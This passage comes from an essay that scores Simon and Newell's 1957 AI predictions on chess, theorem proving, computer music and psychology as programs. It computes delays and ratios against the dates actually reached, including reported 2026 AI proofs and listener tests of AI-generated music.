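In round numbers, it was 30 years late and took four times as long as Simon and Newell allowed.

Simon was also pleased in 1997. By Gobet's account, he said that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error factor. But the prediction took 40 years to come true, 30 more than he had forecast, so the factor was four. In the 1960s, when the writer of the *Dr. Dobb's* article asked him about the prediction, he seemed embarrassed but said it had assumed that more people would work on the problem. The four printed predictions don't mention this condition. He told Berliner that science needs such predictions because they galvanise a field toward important goals. He may well have been right,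 but a forecast made to inspire people is a poor guide to dates. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, he wrote that he would make the same predictions again in an equivalent position.

### Does the rules clause save the forecast?

Read strictly, the forecast requires a machine to win the official title, and none has. When members of an internet chess group discussed in March 1993 when a computer would beat the champion, one doubted that a computer would ever be official champion, because FIDE, the international chess federation, did not let machines hold its titles (Phelps and Whitley, 1993, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*). Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, added that FIDE would not sanction a title match against a computer. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, calls the 1997 contest an exhibition match.

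Simon and Newell's exception for a machine that the rules bar from competing could affect the score in three ways.

The forecast made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. That exception doesn't make the forecast correct, because no program was good enough to win the title by 1967, and tournament organisers in the 1960s were willing to let programs play.

Barring machines from the title could make the forecast void, because the prediction would not cover a barred machine. This is the most literal interpretation. But under it, the forecast could not be wrong, whether a program lost to club players or could have beaten Tigran Petrosian, the champion in 1967.

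The clause is best read as excusing a machine for lacking the title but not for lacking the strength to win it, so the forecast still failed in 1967. The remaining question is when a machine first became strong enough to win the championship if the rules had let it compete. Winning the championship is a harder test than beating Kasparov once, which is why Crocker wanted to wait a few more years.

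Machines passed this harder test within about nine years. In 1963 the former champion Vasily Smyslov argued on Moscow television that a machine could not play better than a man. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reports that by 2004, after a computer had found one mistake after another in a game he was proud of, he said that it could "outdo anyone now". In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. By the strict standard, the forecast came true sometime between 1997 and 2006, 30 to 39 years late, after 4 to 4.9 times the predicted wait.

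If the forecast requires a computer to hold the world title itself, it is still unresolved and at least 59 years late in 2026, though that delay mostly reflects FIDE's rules. The grandmaster David Bronstein came closest to predicting the actual arrangement. On the same programme as Smyslov, he guessed that people and machines would have separate championships by 2000. The machine championship began in 1974.

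### Extending the line

Simon and Newell had no series of ratings to work with in 1957. By 1983 anyone could have drawn a line through the results. Mac Hack played at about 1500 in 1967 and Belle at 2203 in 1983:

rate of progress = (2203 − 1500) ÷ (1983 − 1967) = 703 ÷ 16 ≈ 44 points a year

The highest rating any person had reached by then was Bobby Fischer's 2785:

time remaining = (2785 − 2203) ÷ 44 ≈ 13 years

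The line reaches Fischer's peak in 1996, one year before Deep Blue's victory.

Some of that accuracy is luck. Belle's rating was on the American scale, where top players had higher numbers than on the international one. Hsu and colleagues' figures imply that Kasparov's record rating was about 2900 on the scale they used, and with 2900 as the target, the line crosses in 1999. A forecaster who drew the line in 1967, using 800 for 1956 and 1500 for Mac Hack, would have found a gain of 64 points a year and predicted a champion in 1987. That is ten years too early, but far closer than the forecast that had just failed.

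Exponential growth in computer speed also gave a reason to expect ratings to rise in a fairly straight line. With alpha-beta, searching one ply deeper requires a machine about six times as fast and adds about 200 points. To gain 44 points a year, programs needed a sixfold increase in speed every four and a half years, or a doubling roughly every 21 months. Computers were improving at about that pace. Moravec's figures for the whole period fit as well. He counts a ten-millionfold increase in the move sequences that machines could explore, which is worth about nine plies, or 1,800 points, and the ratings in his chart rise by about 1,900.

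Others projected computer chess ratings forward at the time. Whitley reports that David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who wrote about computer chess, extended the trend from 1967 to 1985 and found that a machine would reach champion level in 1994. The *Dr. Dobb's* article, written while IBM was still building Deep Blue, assumed that machine ratings would rise 40 points a year and those of the best humans 2 points. At those rates, the two would meet in 1997 at about 2820.

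The best-known example is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), they plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the trend to predict, correctly, that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception in a field whose forecasts have mostly done badly. They suggest that other forecasters failed because they chose vague targets such as machine intelligence, while chess has a widely accepted measure of performance. This seems right, though forecasting two years ahead in 1995 was much easier than forecasting ten years ahead in 1957. Getting the exact year right was probably also lucky, since Levy's similar chart was three years off.

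People who relied on inside information instead of the trend line made worse forecasts. The *Dr. Dobb's* writer set aside the line's 1997 crossing and concluded that Simon's prediction might come true in 1994, because the Deep Blue team hoped to play Kasparov then. Hsu and colleagues had written in 1990 that their next machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992". They expected it to search a billion positions a second and have a rating of 3400.

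Both parts of that estimate were too high. Deep Blue reached only a fifth of the planned speed, and not until 1997. It was still about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which should have added some 600 points and made it about 300 points stronger than Kasparov. A player with that lead can expect to score about five points out of six, but Deep Blue scored three and a half. *Dr. Dobb's* had warned that above master level each extra ply seemed to add only about 100 points. The line through past ratings did well partly because those ratings already reflected the ordinary delays and diminishing returns that the builders left out of their estimate.

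### The Levy bet

In August 1968, Levy beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party during a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that within ten years a program would beat Levy. Levy had beaten one of the leading programs without much trouble a few weeks earlier. He offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary of £895, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Donald Michie, their host and a leading British AI researcher, took half the bet. Levy and Newborn (1982) tell the same story in *The Levy Bet*.

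More people joined the bet later, though nobody wrote down the terms. Papert first proposed a five-year bet, but Levy refused because he thought it would be unfair to Papert, so they bet £250 on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, put in another £250. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to write.

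Levy explains in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* that he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In August 1978, as the bet's ten years ran out, he played Chess 4.7 in Toronto and won 3½–1½. The program drew the first game and won the fourth, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Levy was rated 2440 and later put the program's strength at about 1850. A player that much weaker would average about a sixth of a point over five games, so Chess 4.7 did much better than its rating suggested.

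Levy lost to a computer in December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0. McCarthy's forecast was about 11 years late, with a ratio of 2.1. Papert's five-year version would have had a ratio of about 4, as bad as Simon and Newell's. McCarthy's error was smaller than theirs, but his target was also much easier, since the Scottish champion was hundreds of rating points weaker than the world champion.

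### The forecasts that were too late

By the time Levy lost, many experts had become too pessimistic. A panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a machine would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him. He later conceded to Hsu's team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me", and he eventually lost to a machine that searched 200 million.

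The best evidence is a poll from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, which Whitley took from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn. The organisers asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would beat the world champion. The median answer appears to have been about 2000. The mean was 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never", as at least one person did. Hsu said 1994, Hyatt said 2000 and Levy said 2014. Levy evidently didn't believe his own chart from three years earlier, which had pointed to 1994.

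The table treats the milestone as a match victory over the champion, which came in 1997, and uses whole years.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Delay (years) | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Levy's rating chart | 1986 | 1994 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Hsu, in the poll | 1989 | 1994 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Poll median | 1989 | About 2000 | −3 | 0.7 |
| Poll mean | 1989 | 2005 | −8 | 0.5 |
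| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | −17 | 0.3 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | About 2000 | −3 | 0.7 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2020 (end of range) | −23 | 0.1 |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | 1997 | 0 | 1.0 |

Kurzweil's forecast is from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He later gave the predicted date as 1998, which would be even closer to the actual date. Deep Blue's 1997 victory came 30 years after the date forecast in 1957 but before the median date in the 1989 poll, so a writer can present it as late or early by choosing which forecast to cite.

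The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also had doubts, but he isn't in the table because he gave no date. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess. Like the first AI researchers in 1957, Hofstadter thought that great chess required general intelligence, but they expected to achieve that soon and he thought it was a long way off. Chess turned out not to require it, so he was too pessimistic, though the optimists' forecast was still thirty years early.

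Hyatt was pessimistic for a more practical reason. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years puzzling over pawns that have no enemy pawns in their way but no friendly pawns beside them for protection. Such a pawn can win or lose the game. He could usually tell which, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He moved his forecast from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020. He was probably right about this weakness in programs, but they could beat the champion despite it. In 1997, as Kasparov's match against Deep Blue began in New York, Seirawan still expected Kasparov to win easily.

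## An important theorem discovered and proved by a computer

In the second of their 1957 predictions, Simon and Newell expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by November 1967. A computer did this in 1976, 1996 or 2026, depending on how one defines "discover", "prove" and "important". Theorem proving has no ratings like those in chess, so nobody could extrapolate progress toward the prediction or measure how far short the best program was when the ten years ended.

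### What the three words ask for

"Prove" is the easiest word to define. A program proves a theorem if it finds the argument itself, but not if people work out the argument and leave the program to do the calculations, however many there are. A program that relies on a person's hints falls in between.

"Discover" is more awkward, because people discover both proofs and theorems. In 1956 Newell and Simon introduced the Logic Theorist as a system for discovering proofs, but the prediction is about discovering a theorem. Mathematicians do that either by answering an open question that somebody else asked or by coming up with a statement that nobody had thought of. Answering an open question should be enough to satisfy this part of the prediction, since people get credit for it all the time, but cases where a program also came up with the statement are worth noting.

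The test of a theorem's importance should not depend on who found the proof, because a problem can start to look shallow once a machine has solved it. A reasonable test is whether mathematicians outside the field already knew the question and wanted the answer. If nobody had asked the question, specialists have to judge afterwards how far the result goes beyond what was already known.

### The Logic Theorist and SAM

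The Logic Theorist meets only the "prove" part of the forecast, because its theorems all came from *Principia Mathematica*. Its proof of Theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, and its creators submitted a paper on the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, listing the program as a co-author. The journal rejected the paper because it considered a new proof of an elementary known theorem not worth publishing. The program's proofs also came before the forecast.

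In 1969 a group of American researchers published a new lemma from SAM, a program that they steered from a terminal while it ran. The lemma settled a small open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. Few people outside that field had heard of the question, so the lemma doesn't meet Simon and Newell's requirement that the theorem be important. Without that requirement, their forecast would have come true about one year late.

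### The four colour theorem, 1976

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough for any flat map when regions that share a border must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved in June 1976 that they are. The question was famous well beyond graph theory, so the theorem counts as "important", although not much else in mathematics depended on the answer.

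Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that one could shrink each arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring back to the original. If this works for every arrangement, the smallest map that needs five colours can't exist. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

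People therefore chose the strategy and built most of the list, largely by hand, and the computer did the part that was too long for them. It did a little more than arithmetic. Appel and Haken recalled that their program came to combine the tricks they had programmed into it in ways that were often cleverer than their own. John Koch, a graduate student who worked on the checking programs, co-authored one of the two papers, so by the standards applied to people, that part of the work deserved some of the credit. Still, nobody would say that Koch discovered the four colour theorem, and it would be odd to judge the computer by a more generous standard.

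### The Robbins problem, 1996

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them state that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third, with + for "or" and n for "not", is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and gave it to students and visitors, but none of them solved it. In October 1996, EQP, a program written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after searching for about eight days.

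Steve Winker had already shown that deriving any one of a few simpler conditions from the three equations would be enough to prove the theorem, and EQP derived one of them. McCune also chose the settings for the search. But the program found the steps that people had failed to find for sixty years, and they were few enough for mathematicians to check by hand. EQP meets the "prove" part of the forecast much more clearly than the Illinois computer did, and it meets the "discover" part in the sense that it answered a question somebody else had asked.

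The doubt is whether the theorem was important. Logicians and some algebraists cared about the Robbins problem, and newspapers reported the proof mainly because a computer had found it. Most mathematicians had probably never heard of the problem, and the answer did little more than add another way to define a Boolean algebra.

### The results of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had settled so many open questions that it was hard to choose among them. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October that solved 372 major open problems. The forecast was for only one theorem, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI's models had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it gave them.

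The first strong candidate had come in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a suitable square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only barely faster than n, and an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model drew on difficult mathematics that people had developed, but thought it right that no human got credit for the solution. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so the result clearly meets the "prove" requirement. It also meets the "discover" requirement better than the Robbins proof did, because the model found the opposite of what Erdős had believed.

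AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the map near any point. The conjecture was that one can then undo the whole map, also using polynomials. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also makes the conjecture false in all higher dimensions. Checking it takes little more than computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how little people had to do. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, gave it to the model during the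 football World Cup final.

People had posed both of those questions, but in August a model came up with a statement of its own while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and the model instead raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Norman Levinson had proved a minimum of one third in 1974, and people had added only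 about eight percentage points in the half century since.

Anthropic called the result an unintended by-product of the request. A copy of Claude that took its instructions from another copy, not from a person, did part of the work. The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows that in three and a half hours this copy found that the idea in its instructions led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested. OpenAI's October release included what may be another case, a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the best earlier method took about n^2.37. Many specialists expected the true exponent to be 2, so the figure of 2.25 probably came from the model.

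In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the problem is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and that OpenAI put its results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People supplied more of the method than in the earlier cases. Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used.

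#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is the most important of the 2026 results, and probably the one that owes the most to a person. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), drawing on Quanta's coverage, contrasts his months of work with Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge steered the search toward an analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude worked out most of how to carry it through. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Initial Thoughts on RH*, on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), calls him perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but says it is unclear how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing.

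The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four ways volunteers had checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separate checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

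Experts could make little sense of the outline that Alpöge posted alongside the code. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". The Logic Theorist's proofs were chains of formal steps from axioms, so a formal derivation is just the kind of proof that Simon and Newell had in mind. Some people may still feel that an argument nobody understands doesn't count as a proof, and philosophers raised a similar complaint about the four colour theorem, but this is a weak objection to the forecast.

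#### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, both formulas use every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

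A 20 × 20 matrix has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant's conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's proof. Leaving out a constant in the exponent, it is

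2^((log n)^(4/3))

Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2. Once log n exceeds k³, (log n)^(4/3) is larger than k log n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough to exceed every fixed power.

Anthropic's researchers did very little of the mathematics. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that the researchers helped to improve the presentation. There is also little doubt that the result is important, because complexity theorists had regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that some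 problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Anyone who thinks the forecast requires a famous problem solved with almost no human help could choose this proof, which came 69 years and nine days after the Pittsburgh talk.

### Which date to use

In the table, "answer" means the program settled a question people had posed, and "statement" means it also came up with what to prove.

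| Candidate | Date | Discover | Prove | Important | Delay (years) | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | 1956 | No | Yes | No | None (before the forecast) | None |
| SAM's lemma | 1969 | Answer, with help | With help | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Four colour theorem | June 1976 | No | In part | Yes | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Robbins problem | October 1996 | Answer | Yes | Doubtful | 28.9 | 3.9 |
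| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | Answer | Yes | Yes | 58.5 | 6.9 |
| Jacobian conjecture | July 2026 | Answer | Yes | Yes | 58.7 | 6.9 |
| Share of zeros on Riemann's line | August 2026 | Statement | Yes | Yes, to specialists | 58.7 | 6.9 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | Answer | Yes, by a human approach | Yes | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Answer, with help | With help | Yes | 59.0 | 6.9 |
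| VP ≠ VNP | November 2026 | Answer | Yes | Yes | 59.0 | 6.9 |

The reading closest to Simon and Newell's text requires a machine to settle an important open question and find the proof itself. The unit distance disproof was the first result here to do both:

delay = 2026.4 − 1967.9 = 58.5 years

delay ratio = (2026.4 − 1957.9) ÷ (1967.9 − 1957.9) = 68.5 ÷ 10 = 6.85

On this reading, the theorem forecast did far worse than the chess forecast, whose ratio was about 4. This is a little surprising, since in 1957 Simon and Newell already had a program that proved theorems and had nothing comparable in chess.

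The year 1976 could count because the forecast doesn't require the computer to work alone, and Appel and Haken would have had no proof without one. But the forecast says the computer will discover the theorem, and "discover" in its ordinary sense fits the mathematicians better than the computer that assisted them. The case for 1996 is stronger. If the Robbins problem counts as important, EQP met every other condition of the forecast, and the ratio of 3.9 almost matches the one for chess. A scorer who reports only 2026 should at least mention 1996.

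Stricter definitions of "discover" delay the date by only a few months. It moves from May to August 2026 if the computer must also come up with the statement, and to November if the problem must be as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. By comparison, computers took decades to get from small theorems to important ones.

The word "important" matters much more, because removing it moves the fulfilment date from 2026 to 1969. A forecaster can avoid this vagueness by naming the theorem. If Simon and Newell had named the Riemann hypothesis, they would have been just as wrong about 1967, but a scorer would have only one date to look up. A forecaster today could name P versus NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranks as the biggest open problem left in mathematics.

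## Music that critics admire and psychology written as programs

The remaining two predictions of 1957 are harder to judge than those about chess and theorems. One depends on what critics think of a computer's music, and the other on how many psychological theories take the form of programs. Neither had come true by December 2026 on a strict reading. On a lenient one, the music prediction came true about thirty years late and the psychology prediction ten to seventeen years late.

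### How the Illiac composed

The Illiac's music was more than a year old when Simon gave his talk. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, who worked in chemistry at the University of Illinois, wrote the software at night, partly by adapting a program Hiller had used to model rubber molecules. Music students first performed the *Illiac Suite*, a piece for string quartet, on 9 August 1956, according to Berbey's *62 years later, electronic music still created at University*.

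The computer composed by generating notes at random and discarding most of them. Hiller and Isaacson explain in *Illiac Suite for String Quartet* that it produced about a thousand random whole numbers a second, each standing for a note, and tested them against rules of composition. It kept a number that passed and drew another if it failed. If no note could pass, it erased part of the piece and started again.

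If the lower voice has a C and the computer draws an F above it, the two notes make a fourth. Strict two-part counterpoint treats a fourth as a dissonance, so the computer rejects the F and draws again. A G would make a fifth, which is allowed unless the two voices have just moved in parallel from another fifth. In that case the computer draws again and might get an E, which is allowed.

The first movement uses only a few such rules. The second starts with random notes and adds rules until it follows nearly all of strict counterpoint. The third adds rhythm, dynamics and playing instructions, and the fourth chooses each note with probabilities that depend on the notes before it. Hiller and Isaacson sampled the output without picking the best passages, because they wanted "a laboratory notebook" and not a work of art. Their rules mostly prevented mistakes, so adding more probably would not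 have produced a piece that critics admired.

### How Cope's program recombined a composer's work

In 1981, David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on a program he called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. He took its rules from existing music instead of a textbook.

Cope, in *Recombinant Music* (1991), compares it to a dice game by Mozart. The player throws two dice for each of 16 bars, and the total picks one of 11 versions of that bar. This allows 11^16, or about 4.6 × 10^16, different pieces, and they all make musical sense because Mozart wrote the bars to fit together. Ordinary sonatas don't come apart so neatly. When Cope shuffled the beats of two of them at random, he got "musical gibberish". His program avoids this in three steps:

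1. It looks for *signatures*, short patterns that recur in a composer's works, by comparing the steps between notes. One bar of a Mozart sonata moves by 0, −1, 1, 4, −3 and 1 half steps, and the next by 0, −1, 1, 3, −2 and 1. The bars share fewer than half their pitches, but no step differs by more than one half step, so the program can treat them as the same pattern. It keeps signatures whole and in their original place, usually near the end of a phrase.
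2. It labels the other fragments by their job in the harmony, such as tonic (the home chord) or dominant (a chord that leads back to it).
3. It takes the order of these jobs from one existing work, fills each slot with a fragment that does the same job, and shifts the notes up or down so that the melody joins smoothly.

The output therefore has the harmonic plan of a real piece and the composer's habits, but a new surface. Cope still did some of the work by choosing compositions similar enough to combine and, for one imitation of a Mozart sonata, prescribing which phrases should repeat.

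### Can listeners tell the difference?

The best-known test of Cope's program, EMI, took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, a music professor. According to Garcia's *Algorithmic Music* (2015), the audience picked EMI's piece as the real Bach and Larson's as the computer's. Using one pianist kept differences in performance from giving the answer away. But Garcia gives no vote counts, and with only one piece of each kind, the result may reflect Larson's piece more than the program's ability.

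Hofstadter repeated the exercise in lectures, playing a handful of short two-voice pieces and telling listeners that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI. In Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach*, he says that about two thirds usually recognised the genuine Bach, and that those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, Hutson (2016) puts accuracy at about 50% for most non-musicians and only slightly higher for most musicians, but adds that nobody had done a formal study.

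Researchers have since run formal tests on songs from Suno and Udio, services that turn a written description into a finished recording with vocals. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) played people one AI song and one human song and asked which was which. The human songs came from a collection assembled in 2019, before such services existed, so none could be AI-generated. When the experimenters paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing.

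*Melody or Machine* (2025) had listeners compare songs two at a time for realism and converted the results into chess-style ratings. Recent Udio songs scored 1093, and Udio songs from an older benchmark scored 887. By the chess formula, listeners would prefer a recent song about 77% of the time. Some of the AI songs scored higher than the human ones. Since no song can be more human than a human recording, the listeners were probably rewarding polish.

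The figure that newspapers quote most comes from Deezer (2025), which reported that 97% of listeners "failed" to tell which tracks were AI. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks, two by AI and one by people, to 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer, a streaming service. Deezer did not define failure. If it meant getting at least one track wrong, someone who tossed a coin for each would have passed 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of the listeners passed, so by that measure they did much worse than chance, which suggests that something about these tracks misled them. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) identifies the human track as an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy. A different choice of three tracks might have given a very different number. Deezer also licenses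 software that detects AI music, so it benefits if people think they can't detect it themselves.

Even a perfect result in such a test would not settle Simon and Newell's prediction. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that these tests confuse sounding like human music with being good. Plenty of human music is dull, and a program that writes indistinguishable dull music will pass.

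### Do people choose to listen?

AI music makes up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, with play counts manipulated, typically to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

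That would be an unfair measure of demand, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The share had also at least doubled from about 0.5% eleven months earlier. Many people listen to AI-generated music without knowing it. In a November 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but according to Deezer's own data, 57% of people did (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

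A few AI acts have become popular. The Velvet Sundown had around a million monthly Spotify listeners before people found out in 2025 that it was an AI band, as Singh (2025) reported in *Are you listening to bots?*. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an act whose vocals, instruments and image were all AI-generated, reached number one on a Billboard chart of country digital songs, according to DW. Some people now choose AI songs, but there is little sign that they choose them as readily when they know AI made them. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip one without listening.

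In *Who Is AI Music For?*, the commentator Powell (2026) thinks a song from Google's music model could play in a coffee shop without anyone noticing. But when Powell imagines asking for ska punk, the result is generic ska punk, with none of the quirks that make someone love a particular band.

### Do critics grant it "considerable aesthetic value"?

Simon and Newell's test was whether critics would admire the music. Cope's program came closest to passing it in the twentieth century, though reviewers often judged something other than the notes. One local reviewer dismissed a 1989 concert of its music two weeks before it took place. One record company told Cope that the music was not contemporary, and others told him that it was not classical. A computer-controlled piano played the first album, *Bach by Design* (1994), and Garcia reports that the first three reviews were negative because the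 playing sounded stiff. Cope complains in *Facing the Music* (1999) that when people performed the pieces well, critics credited the performers.

Some critics who listened were unimpressed. Jim Aiken, whom Cope quotes, recognised Mozart's turns of phrase but found the result "bad Mozart". *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, a 1994 article in a music theory journal, found the program convincing only on the surface.

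Others were kinder. Cope quotes a writer who thought the program sometimes produced music "as sublime as Mozart's", and Garcia says that a later album, played by humans, got better reviews. UC Santa Cruz (1996) reported "rave reviews" for Cope's opera *Cradle Falling*, but this is weaker evidence because the university employed Cope and the program only helped to write the opera. Still, the prediction had come true by 1999 on the lenient reading, which requires some admiring critics and allows a person to pick out the best pieces.

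The strict reading requires professional critics to find considerable value in music they know a computer wrote, and the reviews of 2026 don't meet that standard. Watanabe (2026), in *K-Iai Keeps the Feeling Running on Heartware*, reviews a dance-pop album as a magazine would review any other release. AI generated and produced the album, but people kept control of its emotional direction, so it isn't clear whose work Watanabe is judging.

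In November 2026 a passenger in Rome posted a clip of a song that his Uber driver had apparently generated on the way to pick him up. It mentioned the passenger and his hotel by name. In *AI Music Is Not Art*, the music writer Holiday Kirk (2026) describes feeling something close to awe, mostly at how quickly a complete song had appeared. Kirk's title still denies that such music is art, though the word "Yet" in the subtitle suggests that it could become art.

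The table dates each test separately, counting from the November 1967 deadline. Only the two rows about critics are readings of the prediction.

| Test | Date passed | Delay (years) | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audience takes a computer's piece for Bach | 1997 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Listeners can't tell AI songs from human ones in random pairs | 2025 | 58 | 6.8 |
| An AI song tops a sales chart | November 2025 | 58 | 6.8 |
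| People who know a song is AI choose it as readily as a human one | Unresolved | At least 59 | At least 6.9 |
| Some critics admire a computer's music (lenient) | By 1999 | At most 32 | At most 4.2 |
| Critics who know its origin grant it considerable value (strict) | Unresolved | At least 59 | At least 6.9 |

### What a theory in program form looks like

The psychology prediction sounds odd today because most people think of a program as a tool for testing a theory. For Simon the program was the theory. Some children, for example, get 52 − 27 wrong. A verbal theory might say that they have trouble with borrowing. A theory in program form has to say what they do instead:

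1. Start with the right-hand column.
2. Subtract the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, and write down the result.
3. Move one column to the left and repeat until there are no columns left.

This program gives 35 for 52 − 27 and 45 for 81 − 46, where the right answers are 25 and 35, but it gets 64 − 31 right. It therefore predicts which problems the child will get wrong and exactly what the child will write. A single unexpected answer counts against the program, whereas a diagnosis of "trouble with borrowing" fits almost any wrong answer.

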